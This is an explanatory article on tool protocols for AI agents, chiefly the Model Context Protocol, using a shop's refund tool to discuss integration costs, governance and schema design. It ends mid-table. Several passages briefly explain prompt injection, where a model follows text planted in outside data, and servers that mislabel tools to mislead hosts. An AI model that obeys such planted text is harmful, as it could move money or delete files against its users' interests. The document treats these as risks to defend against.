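# Tool protocols for AI agents: what capability discovery and structured exchange add over ad hoc integration

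## How AI agents call tools, and what an interface protocol standardises

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, so that it can call outside software and read the results. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a connection to another system to look up an order or move money. A developer can write that connection by hand for one program and one service, which is ad hoc integration. The alternative is a tool protocol, a public set of rules under which a service publishes a machine-readable description of its operations and any program that follows the same rules can call them. A protocol adds capability discovery, which lets a program learn at run time which operations a service offers, and structured exchange, which passes calls, results and errors in an agreed typed format that software can check. The most widely used tool protocol is the Model Context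 Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024.

Hand-written connections and protocol connections both feed the same mechanism, and that mechanism is older than MCP.

### The tool-calling loop

A tool is one operation that a model can call. The host is the program that sends text to the model and carries out its calls (papers also call it the scaffolding or the harness). For each tool, the host holds a name, a free-text tool description of what it does and when to use it, and a schema, which defines the names, types and permitted values of the inputs or outputs in machine-readable form. Together these entries make up the tool catalogue.

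Take an assistant on a shop's website. A customer writes that order 1042 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The assistant needs two outside systems: the shop's order database, which records what the customer bought and which card charge paid for it, and a payment service, which can send the money back. Suppose the catalogue holds two tools, `find_order` and `create_refund`. The exchange then runs like this:

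1. The host sends the model the customer's message and the tool catalogue.
2. The model emits a call: the name `find_order` and the argument 1042.
3. The host runs the database query and adds the result to the conversation, say a charge identifier and an amount of $10.99.
4. The host sends the model the whole conversation again. The model emits a second call, `create_refund`, and copies the charge identifier out of the first result.
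5. The host asks the payment service for the refund and returns the outcome. The model has nothing left to call, so it writes a reply to the customer and the loop ends.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." Each response from Anthropic's models includes a stop reason, and a few lines of code in the host keep running tools as long as that reason is a tool call. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same flow and includes refunding a lost order among its examples of what a tool might do. One response can contain several calls, so each call has an identifier that lets the host match results to requests. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own machines, and the developer's program only reads the results.

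The model receives a text definition of each tool, but not the code behind it. OpenAI's system inserts these definitions into the system message, the instructions at the start of the conversation. They take up part of the model's limited context, and OpenAI bills them as input. If the description of `create_refund` is wrong or deliberately misleading, the model cannot check it against the code.

The customer's message, the catalogue and the database result also arrive in the same conversation, which makes prompt injection possible. In this attack, the model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. In direct injection, the text comes in through the user's prompt. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes indirect injection, in which an attacker plants the text in outside data that the model later reads.

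### Three ways to connect the payment service

The payment company Stripe documents three different routes to its refund operation, which makes it a convenient case.

The oldest way to connect an agent to a service is to write code for that service's API (application programming interface), the set of requests it accepts from other programs. For example, according to Stripe's *Create a refund*, a refund request must name a charge or a related payment object. It may also give an amount as an integer in the smallest currency unit, so $10.99 becomes 1099. Stripe returns a record of the refund, or an error if the shop has already refunded the charge or asks for more than is left on it. The developer writes a function that sends the request, then writes the tool's name, description and schema and adds them to the host's catalogue.

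That takes work, but it gives the developer close control. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the program already has. If the customer has picked the order from a menu, the developer can define a `submit_refund` tool with no parameters and let ordinary code supply the order number, so the model cannot refund the wrong order by miscopying it. A general-purpose server on the internet has no access to the shop's menu, so its refund tool would have to take the order number as a parameter.

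A second route is through a command-line program. The host gives the model one tool, a shell, which runs whatever command the model types. Stripe publishes a program with commands for every type of object in its API. These commands share one pattern, shown in Stripe's *resources* reference, so creating a customer begins `stripe customers create` and a refund would begin `stripe refunds create`. A model that lacks the details can add `--help` to a command and read the list of operations, which is a form of run-time discovery without a protocol. Models also get a lot of practice with shells. Anthropic publishes its own schema for a shell tool and has trained its model, Claude, on thousands of successful runs with that schema and a few others. Anthropic says that, as a result, Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. The drawback is that a shell that can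 issue a refund can usually run many other commands too.

The third route is a protocol server, a program that offers tools or data to hosts through the protocol. Stripe runs one at a single web address. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* gives set-up instructions for hosts including Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, ChatGPT and VS Code, and for several of them setup takes only one command or a few lines of configuration containing that address. Stripe writes and can change the refund function and the tool description, so the shop's developer doesn't have to write them. Stripe marks creating a refund as an operation that needs human confirmation. Because of prompt injection, it also advises users to turn on their host's approval step and to be careful when combining its server with others.

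None of this helps with the order database, which belongs to the shop and which Stripe's server has no access to. The shop can write a direct query or build a small MCP server, which is worthwhile mainly if more than one host will use it. A real refund assistant may well reach its payment service through a protocol and its own database through twenty lines of code.

### MCP's roles and primitives

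MCP divides the work between a host, its clients and the servers. A client is the part of the host that exchanges protocol messages with a server. In the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), each client communicates with exactly one server, so a refund assistant that uses MCP for both systems has one host, two clients and two servers. A server can be a process on the same computer or a remote service. Outside the specification, "MCP client" can mean the whole application, as it does in Anthropic's launch announcement and Stripe's instructions.

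The host sits between the servers by design. It holds the full conversation, asks the user for consent and enforces security policy, while each server should receive only the context it needs. One of the Model Context Protocol's design principles is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" one another. The charge identifier travels from the order server to the payment server through the host and the model.

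Servers can offer tools, resources and prompts, and the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) separates them by who controls their use. The model chooses when to call a tool. Resources are data, such as a file's contents, that the host application attaches to the conversation. Prompts are templates that a user picks, often from a menu or by typing a slash command. In the shop, `create_refund` would be a tool, the written returns policy could be a resource, and a support worker might start a standard complaint procedure from a prompt.

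The protocol defines two main requests for tools. A client sends `tools/list` to get the tool definitions, and `tools/call`, with a tool's name and arguments, to get a result. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires each definition to have a name and an input schema, and also allows a description, a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations about the tool's behaviour. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that the revision of 28 July 2026 removed the opening handshake and made each request self-contained, with its own protocol version.

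These messages pass between the host and the server, and the loop between the host and the model remains in place. The host fetches the tool definitions and adds them to the catalogue in the format its model expects. When the model emits a call in OpenAI's or Anthropic's format, the client converts it into a `tools/call` request and returns the result. A host can therefore change its model without any change to the servers.

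### A protocol, an API and the interface the model sees

An API is specific to a particular service. Stripe's API, for example, specifies that a refund needs a charge and may have an amount. MCP standardises how a client asks for a list of operations and how it calls one, whatever the operations are. It doesn't specify anything about refunds, so two payment companies can both run valid MCP servers whose refund tools share no parameter names. Stripe's MCP server is a layer on top of Stripe's API, which still handles the refund.

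How a host presents tools to the model is a separate choice from how it communicates with the server. The Model Context Protocol leaves implementations free to expose tools "through any interface pattern that suits their needs". Most simply, a host copies the definitions into the catalogue. It could also present the same tools as commands the model types into a shell, or as functions the model calls from a program it writes. The host would still send `tools/call` to the server, but the model would never see an MCP message. Arguments about "MCP versus the command line" often conflate these two choices, and a test that changes both at once cannot show which of them made the difference.

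Server developers have the same freedom. On npm, a public directory of JavaScript packages, the listing for an earlier version of Stripe's server had a separate entry for each operation, such as `refunds.create`. The current server covers most of the API with four general tools: one searches for API methods by keyword, one fetches the details of a method, one reads data and one writes it. Stripe says this opens up much of the API without filling the model's context window. Both versions are MCP servers and use the same underlying refund operation, but with the current one a model has to find the refund method before it can call it.

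### From service descriptions to MCP

Machine-readable descriptions of services are much older than language models that can use them. The Web Services Description Language dates from 2001. OpenAPI, which grew out of the Swagger project, later did a similar job for ordinary web APIs by listing their addresses, parameters and responses in a file. Programmers and their code-generation tools were the main users of these files, and they used them before the finished program ran.

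The nearer precedent is the Language Server Protocol, which Microsoft published in 2016 for text editors. Before that, each editor tended to need its own plug-in for each programming language. With the protocol, one program that could complete names and find errors in a language could serve any editor that followed the protocol. Hou and colleagues name it as an inspiration for MCP, in which AI applications take the place of the editors.

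In 2023 commercial products began using language models to read interface descriptions, an idea researchers had already tried in schema-guided dialogue. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT plugins in March: a developer hosted an OpenAPI file, and ChatGPT used it to call the service. Function calling followed in June and gave developers the loop described above. According to Hou and colleagues' comparison, plugins simplified integration only within one platform. Function calling defined how OpenAI's models would express a call, but each developer still had to connect the call to a service.

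David Soria Parra, an engineer at Anthropic, proposed an open protocol to his colleague Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, and the company released it on 25 November. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) says that every new data source needed its own custom implementation, and that a single protocol was meant to replace these integrations. The announcement did not measure how much work this would save. The first version came with ready-made servers for systems including Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and the Postgres database, and the Claude desktop application could connect to servers on the user's machine. Support for remote servers, with rules for authorisation, came in March 2025.

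Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, on 9 December 2025. The foundation also started with goose, an agent from the payments company Block, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving coding agents instructions about a project (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The current revision of MCP dates from July 2026. The maintainers' target date for the next is 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026).

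The usual measure of adoption is downloads of the software development kits (SDKs), the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) reported over 97 million downloads a month and 10,000 active servers at the time of the donation. A year later, *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reported more than 700 million downloads in the 30 days up to 23 November 2026 and 5 billion since launch, more than 4.5 billion of them in the preceding year.

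A sevenfold rise in SDK downloads in a year is good evidence that far more software now includes MCP, but it doesn't measure how many people use MCP or how many tool calls agents make. An automated test system that reinstalls its libraries on every run adds a download each time, and many programmers receive an SDK only because another package depends on it. Conversely, a company can download an SDK once and serve a million customers with it. Figures on actual use are scarcer and come from single companies. In the Model Context Protocol's July announcement, Austin Parker of the monitoring company Honeycomb praised MCP's adoption and said that nearly 20% of Honeycomb's monthly interactive queries come from agents.

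## Does a shared protocol reduce integration work?

Anthropic presented MCP as a replacement for building a separate implementation for every data source. Download counts show that developers have adopted it, but they don't measure whether it saved them work. The usual argument that it does is that a shared protocol reduces the number of connections developers have to build. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (Schlapbach, 2026) gives the example of three hosts and three tools, which need nine custom integrations without a protocol and six standard connections with one. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song et al., 2026) makes the same argument in general terms and describes what happened when Alibaba Cloud put MCP into production.

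### Counting the connections

Suppose N hosts each need to reach M tools. "Tool" in this argument usually means a whole service, such as a payment company, rather than a single operation, such as a refund. Without a protocol, developers write one adapter for each pair, which makes N × M adapters. With a protocol, each host needs one client and each service needs one server, which makes N + M implementations. For 30 services, the count falls from 120 to 34 if there are 4 hosts, but rises from 30 to 31 if there is only 1.

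An adapter and a protocol implementation may cost different amounts, so the count alone doesn't settle the matter. Let *a* be the cost of one adapter and *c* the average cost of making one host or service conform to the protocol. The adapters cost *a*NM in total and the protocol costs *c*(N + M), so the protocol is cheaper when

*c*/*a* < NM/(N + M)

With 4 hosts and 30 services, the right-hand side is 120/34, or about 3.5, so the protocol reduces total work even if conforming to it takes three times as much work as writing an adapter. With 1 host, the right-hand side is 30/31, so conforming has to take slightly less work than writing an adapter. Adding services hardly changes this, because with a single host the right-hand side stays below 1 for any M. Adding a second host while keeping 30 services raises it to almost 1.9.

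This calculation rests on five premises:

- Every host needs every service.
- A client or server, once written, works with everything on the other side.
- Once both sides conform, connecting a particular pair costs nothing more.
- Adapters stay expensive to write.
- Nobody has to do the work again later.

Developers would never have written most of the adapters that NM counts. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites a count by Guo and colleagues of 8,060 MCP servers and 341 clients, which multiply to more than 2.7 million adapters. A fairer estimate replaces NM with the number of pairs that people actually use. If an adapter takes as much work as a protocol implementation, the protocol saves work once that number passes 8,401, or about 1.04 hosts per server. Stripe's server, which has set-up instructions for at least five hosts, is well above that threshold,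 while a server that one person wrote for one host is below it.

### Who does the work

The formula counts the total integration work, which is split among the developers of hosts and services. With 1 host and 30 services, the protocol saves no work overall. But if the services' owners have already built the 30 servers, the host's developer needs only one client and some configuration instead of 30 adapters. Much of the saving a developer sees is therefore work that has moved to someone else. That can still be a good arrangement, since Stripe knows its own API better than its customers do.

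By contrast, nobody else will write a server for the shop's order database, so the shop would have to do all the work of conforming to the protocol.

Services that already have a machine-readable API description may not need much new code. Li and colleagues contrast roughly 10,000 MCP servers with 1,275,568 valid OpenAPI descriptions that an earlier study had collected. They use a gateway, a program that sits between hosts and services and turns each API operation into one MCP tool. The translation adds a median of at most 143 microseconds to a call. The gateway brings *c* close to zero for each service behind it, but somebody has to build and run the gateway, and an API with hundreds of operations becomes hundreds of tools.

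### Versions and optional features

One server can work with every host only if they all use compatible versions of the protocol. By Li and colleagues' count, MCP went through four versions in 13 months. During that time it had two ways of carrying messages to remote servers, the older HTTP+SSE and the newer Streamable HTTP. Only a small fraction of the 184 servers on one commercial platform supported both, and more than half of publicly available clients supported only HTTP+SSE. Early versions also set no standard method of authentication, so server developers chose their own.

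If everyone has to support two incompatible versions, and the second takes as much work as the first, the total work of supporting the protocol doubles. With 4 hosts and 30 services, the break-even value of *c*/*a* drops from 3.5 to about 1.8. In practice, the second version should take less work, because an SDK or a gateway can handle much of the difference. For example, Alibaba's gateway translates between the two transports so that neither side has to change.

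Differences between hosts are harder to remove when features are optional. MCP now has extensions, which a host or server may support or ignore. One of them, MCP Apps, lets a server supply an interactive page for the host to display. Jones (2026), in *MCP Is Growing Up*, points out that when one side lacks an extension, the connection still works without it. A developer who wants a server to reach every host therefore has to provide a plain-text version of the page as well. The protocol guarantees a common core, but users of different hosts may get different features from the same server.

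The effort needed to conform also differs greatly between servers and clients. An August 2026 audit reported in Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* found that the PHP SDK passed all 67 of its server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests. Almost all the failures concerned OAuth, the standard way for a user to grant a program access to an account. A PHP programmer can write a server with little trouble, but a client that has to log in to other companies' servers is much harder to write. The Model Context Protocol maintainers likewise say that implementers spend most of their integration time on authorisation.

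### Meaning, and the work left for each pair

Li and colleagues state explicitly that MCP standardises interoperability but not meaning. If the shop leaves Stripe for another payment company, its MCP client works with the new server immediately, but the new refund tool may take an amount in dollars where Stripe takes cents, or require a reason code that the shop has never recorded.

The model can largely handle the difference by reading the new description and filling in the new parameters, where a developer would once have rewritten the adapter. But this saving comes more from the model than from the protocol, and models make mistakes. Marro and Torr (2025) warn in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that agents can invent correspondences between fields or leave out critical ones, and so corrupt data silently. A call can be valid even if it refunds the wrong amount.

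So someone should test each host with each service that matters. Call the cost of testing one pair *t*. Hand-written adapters need the same tests, so *a* already includes *t*, and the protocol can only save the remainder. The condition becomes

*c*/(*a* − *t*) < NM/(N + M)

If testing makes up half the work on an adapter, the break-even value of *c*/*a*, again for 4 hosts and 30 services, falls to about 1.8. The testing work *t* is close to zero for a weather lookup but may be most of the work for refunds, in which case a protocol saves much less than the number of connections suggests.

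### If the model can write the adapter

Marro and Torr go further, arguing that integration takes little work with agents, with or without an agreed interface. A language model can read an API's documentation and write the code that connects to it. Where a service has no API, an agent can click through its website. They call this a "universal adapter" and point to WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, where the best score rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people. A model that types `--help` to learn Stripe's commands does the same thing on a small scale. If *a* falls far enough, writing 120 adapters takes too little work to justify a protocol.

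But the same model can write MCP servers and clients, so *c* falls too, and it isn't obvious which way the ratio moves. The connection still has to be used and maintained. An agent that works out an interface afresh for each task has more text to read and another chance to make a mistake each time. If it saves the code it wrote, the developer again has an adapter to maintain. Marro and Torr acknowledge most of this. They say a minor change to a web page or an API response can break such an integration in ways that are hard to trace, and every prompt template and parsing rule becomes more code to maintain. They also expect some companies to swap dependence on a service for dependence on an agent supplier.

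They still call for open protocols, naming MCP among them, and want agents to be able to translate between competing ones. Their evidence shows that agents can operate interfaces they have never seen, which makes a good case for skipping the protocol on a one-off job. But it doesn't show whether working that way for a year would cost less than maintaining a server.

### The July 2026 revision as a test of maintenance

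A protocol also changes who has to do repairs. With 4 hosts and 30 services, a change to one service's API requires updating four hand-written adapters without a protocol but only one server with it, so the protocol saves three updates. But an incompatible change to the protocol itself can require updating all 34 implementations, which would not be needed with hand-written adapters. If every update takes the same effort, the protocol reduces total work once the services make 12 incompatible changes between one breaking revision and the next. Thirty services can easily make that many if breaking revisions are rare.

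The revision of 28 July 2026 broke compatibility with earlier versions. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of the opening handshake and of sessions, which had let a server remember a client between requests. Developers had warning, since the maintainers set out their plan in December 2025 and published a release candidate in May 2026. But the maintainers skipped formal deprecation, in which a feature stays in the specification for a while after the warning. They had also skipped it for batching, a way of sending several messages together, which they added in March 2025 and removed in June.

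The maintainers conceded "some migration cost", chiefly for developers who relied on session identifiers, but didn't quantify it. The Agentic AI Foundation expected most servers that only look things up to need modest updates, and advised a broader review for servers that depend on sessions, browser state or long-running work. PPC Land (2026) reported that advertising technology companies had to rebuild their servers. SDK maintainers did part of the migration work. They had ten weeks with a fixed draft, and the TypeScript, Python, Go and C# SDKs all supported the new version on release day. Hosts took longer to add support. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described it as still rolling out across the company's products. Operators of large remote servers benefited because they no longer have to send each client's requests to the same machine or keep a shared store of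 sessions.

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers wrote in the release-candidate announcement that they don't intend breaking changes to be the norm, and they set out three measures to prevent them.

One is a deprecation rule in the Model Context Protocol lifecycle policy, which normally keeps a feature in the specification for at least twelve months after the release of the revision that deprecates it. The maintainers can shorten this to ninety days for an active security risk. Had the rule applied earlier, the handshake would have stayed in the specification for at least another year. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) lists the first revision on or after 28 July 2027 as the earliest that could remove Roots, Sampling and Logging, which the July revision deprecated. The revision planned for March 2027 therefore can't remove them. It could remove the HTTP+SSE transport,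 which users had been warned about since 2025 and which got only a three-month grace period.

The maintainers have yet to remove anything under this policy, so its value is unproven. They also acknowledge that if an SDK supports only the latest revision, a developer who rarely updates can miss the warning by going from a version before it to one after the removal. Supporting old versions forever would avoid this, but large implementers told the maintainers that this was "corrosive tech debt".

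Extensions, another of the measures, have their own version numbers, so their developers can change them without a new revision of the core. The maintainers moved Tasks, a feature for long-running work, out of the core and into an extension, and anyone who had built on the experimental version had to migrate. Extensions also reduce uniformity. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* doesn't require them even for its top tier, so a developer can't count on an SDK supporting them.

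The last is a conformance suite, a shared set of tests for SDKs. A proposal that changes observable behaviour now needs a matching test before it becomes final. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind this rule, SDK maintainers translate English prose into code, and tests written late had sometimes exposed disagreements between two supposedly compliant SDKs. An SDK must pass every applicable required test for the top tier and 80% of them for the next.

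An SDK can pass the official tests without enforcing the whole specification. In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the Python and TypeScript SDKs with the November 2025 revision, rule by rule, and then sent them invalid messages. Both SDKs had passed all 42 applicable official checks, yet the researchers confirmed 13 gaps in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript one. Most were missing checks on the form of a value, such as whether a web address is valid. The official tests mainly send valid messages, so they were unlikely to find these gaps.

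The gaps probably do little harm to integration work, because an SDK that is too lenient still accepts every correct message, but they can cause problems where SDKs differ. Eleven of them were format checks missing only from the TypeScript SDK, so a malformed address could pass unnoticed in a TypeScript host and fail in a Python one. The server's developer would then have to test with both, which is the kind of pair-by-pair work that a protocol is supposed to remove.

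### Who decides on changes

Anyone can propose a change to MCP, but under the Model Context Protocol governance rules, only the Core Maintainers, who meet every two weeks, vote on proposals. Two of them, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, are Lead Maintainers and can veto any of the group's decisions. They also appoint and remove the other Core Maintainers, currently six people, and can hold their own positions for life under the Model Context Protocol contributor rules. After the group accepts a proposal, its author completes the specification text, a reference implementation and any conformance test it needs before it becomes final. Removing a deprecated feature takes only a maintainers' decision, although the release-candidate announcement said each removal would need a separate proposal.

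The move to the Agentic AI Foundation changed little here. According to Soria Parra, the foundation's board handles budgets, membership and new projects, while MCP keeps control of its technical direction. Maintainer seats belong to individuals, not companies. The Core Maintainers include Paul Carleton of Anthropic and Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services, whose appointment Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in April. Companies that build on MCP can propose changes or object to them, but eight people can commit all of those companies to the next migration. Only the Lead Maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules, and those changes need approval from two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and from LF Projects, the legal entity that houses the project.

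## Tool schemas: what a machine-readable description states and what it leaves out

Each MCP server's author writes its tool definitions, using fields set by MCP's maintainers. The host and the model rely almost entirely on these definitions when they use the tools. Refunds are a good test of how far a definition can guide them, because a wrong call moves money.

### The refund tool in full

Here is a complete definition of `create_refund` under the July 2026 revision. It is invented, but follows the rules of Stripe's API.

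```json
{
  "name": "create_refund",
  "title": "Refund a card payment",
  "description": "Return all or part of a card payment to the customer. Use after find_order has returned the charge, and only if the customer wants money back. A refund cannot be reversed.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "charge_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The charge to refund, as returned by find_order"
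      },
      "amount": {
        "type": "integer",
        "minimum": 1,
        "description": "Amount in cents: 1099 means $10.99"
      }
    },
    "required": ["charge_id", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "refund_id": { "type": "string" },
      "status": { "enum": ["pending", "succeeded", "failed"] }
    },
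    "required": ["refund_id", "status"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": false,
    "openWorldHint": true
  }
}
```

The Model Context Protocol recommends a `name` of at most 128 characters, using only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. The `title` is for people, who may see it in a menu. The `description` is for the model, and here it includes a warning that a refund is final.

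The `inputSchema` defines the arguments in JSON Schema, a public standard for describing structured data. The arguments must form an object, which is a set of named values. The model must supply both `charge_id`, which is text, and `amount`, which is a whole number of at least 1. The line `additionalProperties: false` forbids any other argument, so a call with an invented `currency` argument would be invalid. The optional `outputSchema` defines the result in the same way, and a server that publishes one must return results that match it. The `annotations` are yes-or-no hints about the tool's behaviour.

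### Valid calls that are still wrong

Suppose order 1042 has the charge `ch_7Kd` for $10.99, and the model gives the amount in dollars:

`{"charge_id": "ch_7Kd", "amount": 10.99}`

This call fails validation because 10.99 isn't a whole number, and the model can read the error and try again. But the same mistake on a $45.00 order produces a valid call:

`{"charge_id": "ch_9Qm", "amount": 45}`

The customer gets 45 cents. The payment service would treat the request as valid, since a shop may want to make a small partial refund. If a service counts in dollars, the refund could instead be too large. An amount of 1099, intended as $10.99, would then mean $1,099, which the service would refuse on a $10.99 charge but might pay on a larger one.

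The definition gives the unit only in the description of `amount`, which validators ignore. The author could make the unit checkable by requiring the amount as a string with two decimal places, such as "45.00". Both 45 and 4500 would then be invalid, and the server would convert the amount to cents.

The author can't fix a refund of the wrong order in this way:

`{"charge_id": "ch_3Rt", "amount": 1099}`

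If `ch_3Rt` is another customer's charge, this call is still valid but refunds the wrong person. A schema can define the format of a charge identifier, but which identifier is right depends on the conversation. The shop has to prevent this mistake another way, such as by having ordinary code fill in the identifier or a staff member approve the refund.

### What full JSON Schema adds

JSON Schema can express more than the refund tool needs, but MCP used to permit only part of it. McBride and Hungerford (2026), in *Tools inputSchema & outputSchema Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12*, explain that the top level of an input schema could contain only `type`, `properties` and `required`. The July 2026 revision adopted their proposal to allow all of JSON Schema 2020-12, as long as the arguments still form an object.

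One gain is that authors can now define alternatives, such as Stripe's choice between a charge and a related payment object. Under the old rules, an author would have made both parameters optional and explained the choice in the description, so a call with neither would have passed validation and failed at Stripe. The author can now add this to the input schema, after defining both parameters:

```json
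"oneOf": [
  { "required": ["charge_id"] },
  { "required": ["payment_id"] }
]
```

A call that names both or neither is now invalid. Schema authors can also set conditions, such as requiring a note whenever the reason for a refund is fraud, and can define a structure once and refer to it from several places.

Output schemas no longer have restrictions. Previously, a tool's structured result had to be an object, so a tool that listed refunds had to wrap the list in an object. FastMCP, a popular Python SDK, did this automatically, and the client needed matching code to unwrap the result. McBride and Hungerford cite a bug in which one schema without `type: object` broke every tool on a server.

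Hosts that predate the change may reject a list or fail to process `oneOf`, so a server that returns a list must also send the same data as text. The extra features also create security risks, because a schema can refer to another schema at a web address. If hosts fetched these automatically, a malicious definition could make a host send requests to machines inside a company's network. McBride and Hungerford prohibit automatic fetching. They also recommend limiting a schema's depth and the time spent on validation, because a complex schema can tie up the program that checks it.

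### Behaviour annotations

Some facts about a tool have nothing to do with the form of its arguments. The revision of March 2025 introduced four hints for them, which Model Context Protocol (2026) reviewed a year later:

- `readOnlyHint`: whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged. A refund doesn't.
- `destructiveHint`: whether a change destroys something or only adds to what is there. A refund adds a record, but the shop can't take the money back, so `true` is the careful choice.
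- `idempotentHint`: whether repeating the same call is safe. Two identical $10 refunds on a $45 charge would pay out $20, so the value is `false`.
- `openWorldHint`: whether the tool deals with outside entities. Depending on where the server runs, "outside" can mean beyond the company's network or beyond a single machine.

The refund tool's four values are also the protocol's defaults, so a host that follows the specification would treat the tool the same way if they were omitted. The hints matter more for `find_order`, because if its author sets `readOnlyHint` to `true`, a host that trusts the server can look up an order without asking the user first.

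The main difficulty with annotations is trust. When the maintainers first discussed them, Justin Spahr-Summers asked what use a client could make of a flag it couldn't trust. They compromised by making every annotation a hint. Clients must not trust hints from untrusted servers, and each client decides how much weight to give the rest. Because a dishonest server can mark a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files, Model Context Protocol advises developers to use sandboxes or network controls wherever they need a guarantee.

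Hosts have made limited use of the hints. Many servers leave them out, and hosts vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. As of March 2026, no Model Context Protocol (MCP) client let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in its approval prompts. The closest equivalent was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had turned on. Even so, the MCP interest group on annotations lists six proposals to change or extend them.

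### The part the model can't see

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, define a tool as a combination of four things:

*tool* = ⟨*name*, *description*, *schema*, *implementation*⟩

The model has to choose a tool from its name, description and schema alone, without seeing its code, so it may overlook a suitable tool or pick an unsuitable one.

A model can also choose the right tool and still fail because the schema doesn't match the code. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) found this problem in StableToolBench, a collection of tools used to test agents. Some of its schemas misstated what the real API required, so sensible calls returned errors. The researchers had an agent make test calls and correct the schemas from the results. For example, if the API returned an error about a missing parameter, the agent marked that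 parameter as required. They did this before comparing methods, because otherwise a model would have lost marks for following the schema it was given.

### Schema-guided dialogue

The idea that a model can operate a service from its description alone comes from research on voice assistants. By 2019, assistants such as Google's had to support more and more services, and developers usually needed new training conversations for each one. *Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents* (Rastogi, Zang and colleagues, 2019) proposed that each service supply a schema instead, and that one model read the schemas of all services.

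A schema in Google Research's system lists a service's intents, which correspond to tools, and its slots, which correspond to parameters. Every intent and slot has a plain-language description. Each intent also lists its required slots, its optional slots with their default values, and the slots returned in its results. A flag called `is_transactional` is true for a booking or purchase and false for a search. In one of the published sample conversations, the assistant repeats the number of tickets, the game and the date, and buys the tickets only after the user confirms.

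Their model used BERT, an early language model, to convert each description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It did the same for the user's latest message together with the assistant's message before it. Small trained layers then compared the vectors to predict which intent the user wanted, which slots the user was asking about and what value each slot should take. For slots with a fixed list of values, the model scored every value. For open-ended slots, such as a city, it picked a span of words from the conversation. None of the trained weights were specific to one service, so adding a service required only a new schema.

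The researchers trained this model on about 16,000 conversations with 26 services, then tested it on a mix of familiar and new ones. It identified the user's intent correctly on 90.6% of turns and did well even with unfamiliar services. It was much worse at filling in the details, getting every slot right on only 25.4% of turns. Payment services, which were not in the training data, scored 11.5%, compared with 62.0% for a weather service that was. Rastogi and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to values the model had not seen in training. Current models are far more capable than BERT, but the same difference appears in the refund example, where choosing `create_refund` is easy and supplying the right charge and amount is harder.

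The wording of schemas also mattered. *SGD-X* (2022) rewrote every schema in the dataset in several styles without changing its meaning. Neither of the two leading models it tested generalised well across the versions.

The 2019 experiments leave out a problem that every MCP host faces, which is that tool descriptions written by thousands of strangers may be inaccurate or deliberately misleading. Google's researchers wrote all 45 services in the dataset themselves, as simple simulations, so the people describing the services knew exactly what the code did and had no reason to mislead.

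### Five principles for writing schemas

Schlapbach compares schema-guided dialogue with MCP and derives five principles for schemas that language models will read. The table applies each principle to the refund tool and gives the paper's support for it.

| Principle | What it asks of `create_refund` | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic completeness over syntactic precision | Explain when to refund and what the amount counts, not just its type | Earlier research on dialogue and language models |
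| Explicit action boundaries | Mark the tool as one that changes something | The dialogue dataset's transactional mark, and experience with an in-house system |
| Failure mode documentation | List likely errors and what to do about each | Analogy with the error codes in OpenAPI files |
| Progressive disclosure compatibility | Keep a one-line summary separate from the full details | Measurements of how much text it saves |
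| Inter-tool relationship declaration | State in a machine-readable field that `charge_id` comes from `find_order` | Argument, and a count of dependencies in the in-house system |

Semantic completeness has the best evidence, because the dialogue experiments tested whether models could work from descriptions and how sensitive they were to the wording. Progressive disclosure also has quantitative evidence, but it covers the resources used to read definitions and doesn't establish that models make better calls. The other three principles are supported mostly by argument. Schlapbach's in-house system has more than ten agents and over 1,000 dependencies between tools, which makes it plausible that explicit declarations would help, but the paper doesn't compare agents with and without them. Schlapbach acknowledges that the principles haven't been fully tested and calls for experiments that vary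 one at a time.

The paper also wrongly states that MCP has no explicit mark for transactional operations and relies on tool-name prefixes such as `get_` and `create_`. MCP's behaviour annotations were a year old when the paper appeared. It could fairly have objected that these annotations are optional and that hosts often can't trust them.

MCP lacks standard fields for errors and for relationships between tools. An author can put both in the description, as the refund tool does with `find_order`. The model can read them there, but ordinary software can't reliably check them. MCP also lets authors attach custom fields to a definition. A company that runs both the host and the server could use these to declare dependencies, but other hosts would ignore them.

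### Defects in published descriptions

Wang and colleagues collected 10,831 MCP servers from five public directories in March 2025 and extracted each tool's description and code. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, compare the two, list any problems and group similar ones. This produced 18 kinds of defect, which the researchers sorted into four categories.

| Group | Defects and number of cases |
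| --- | --- |
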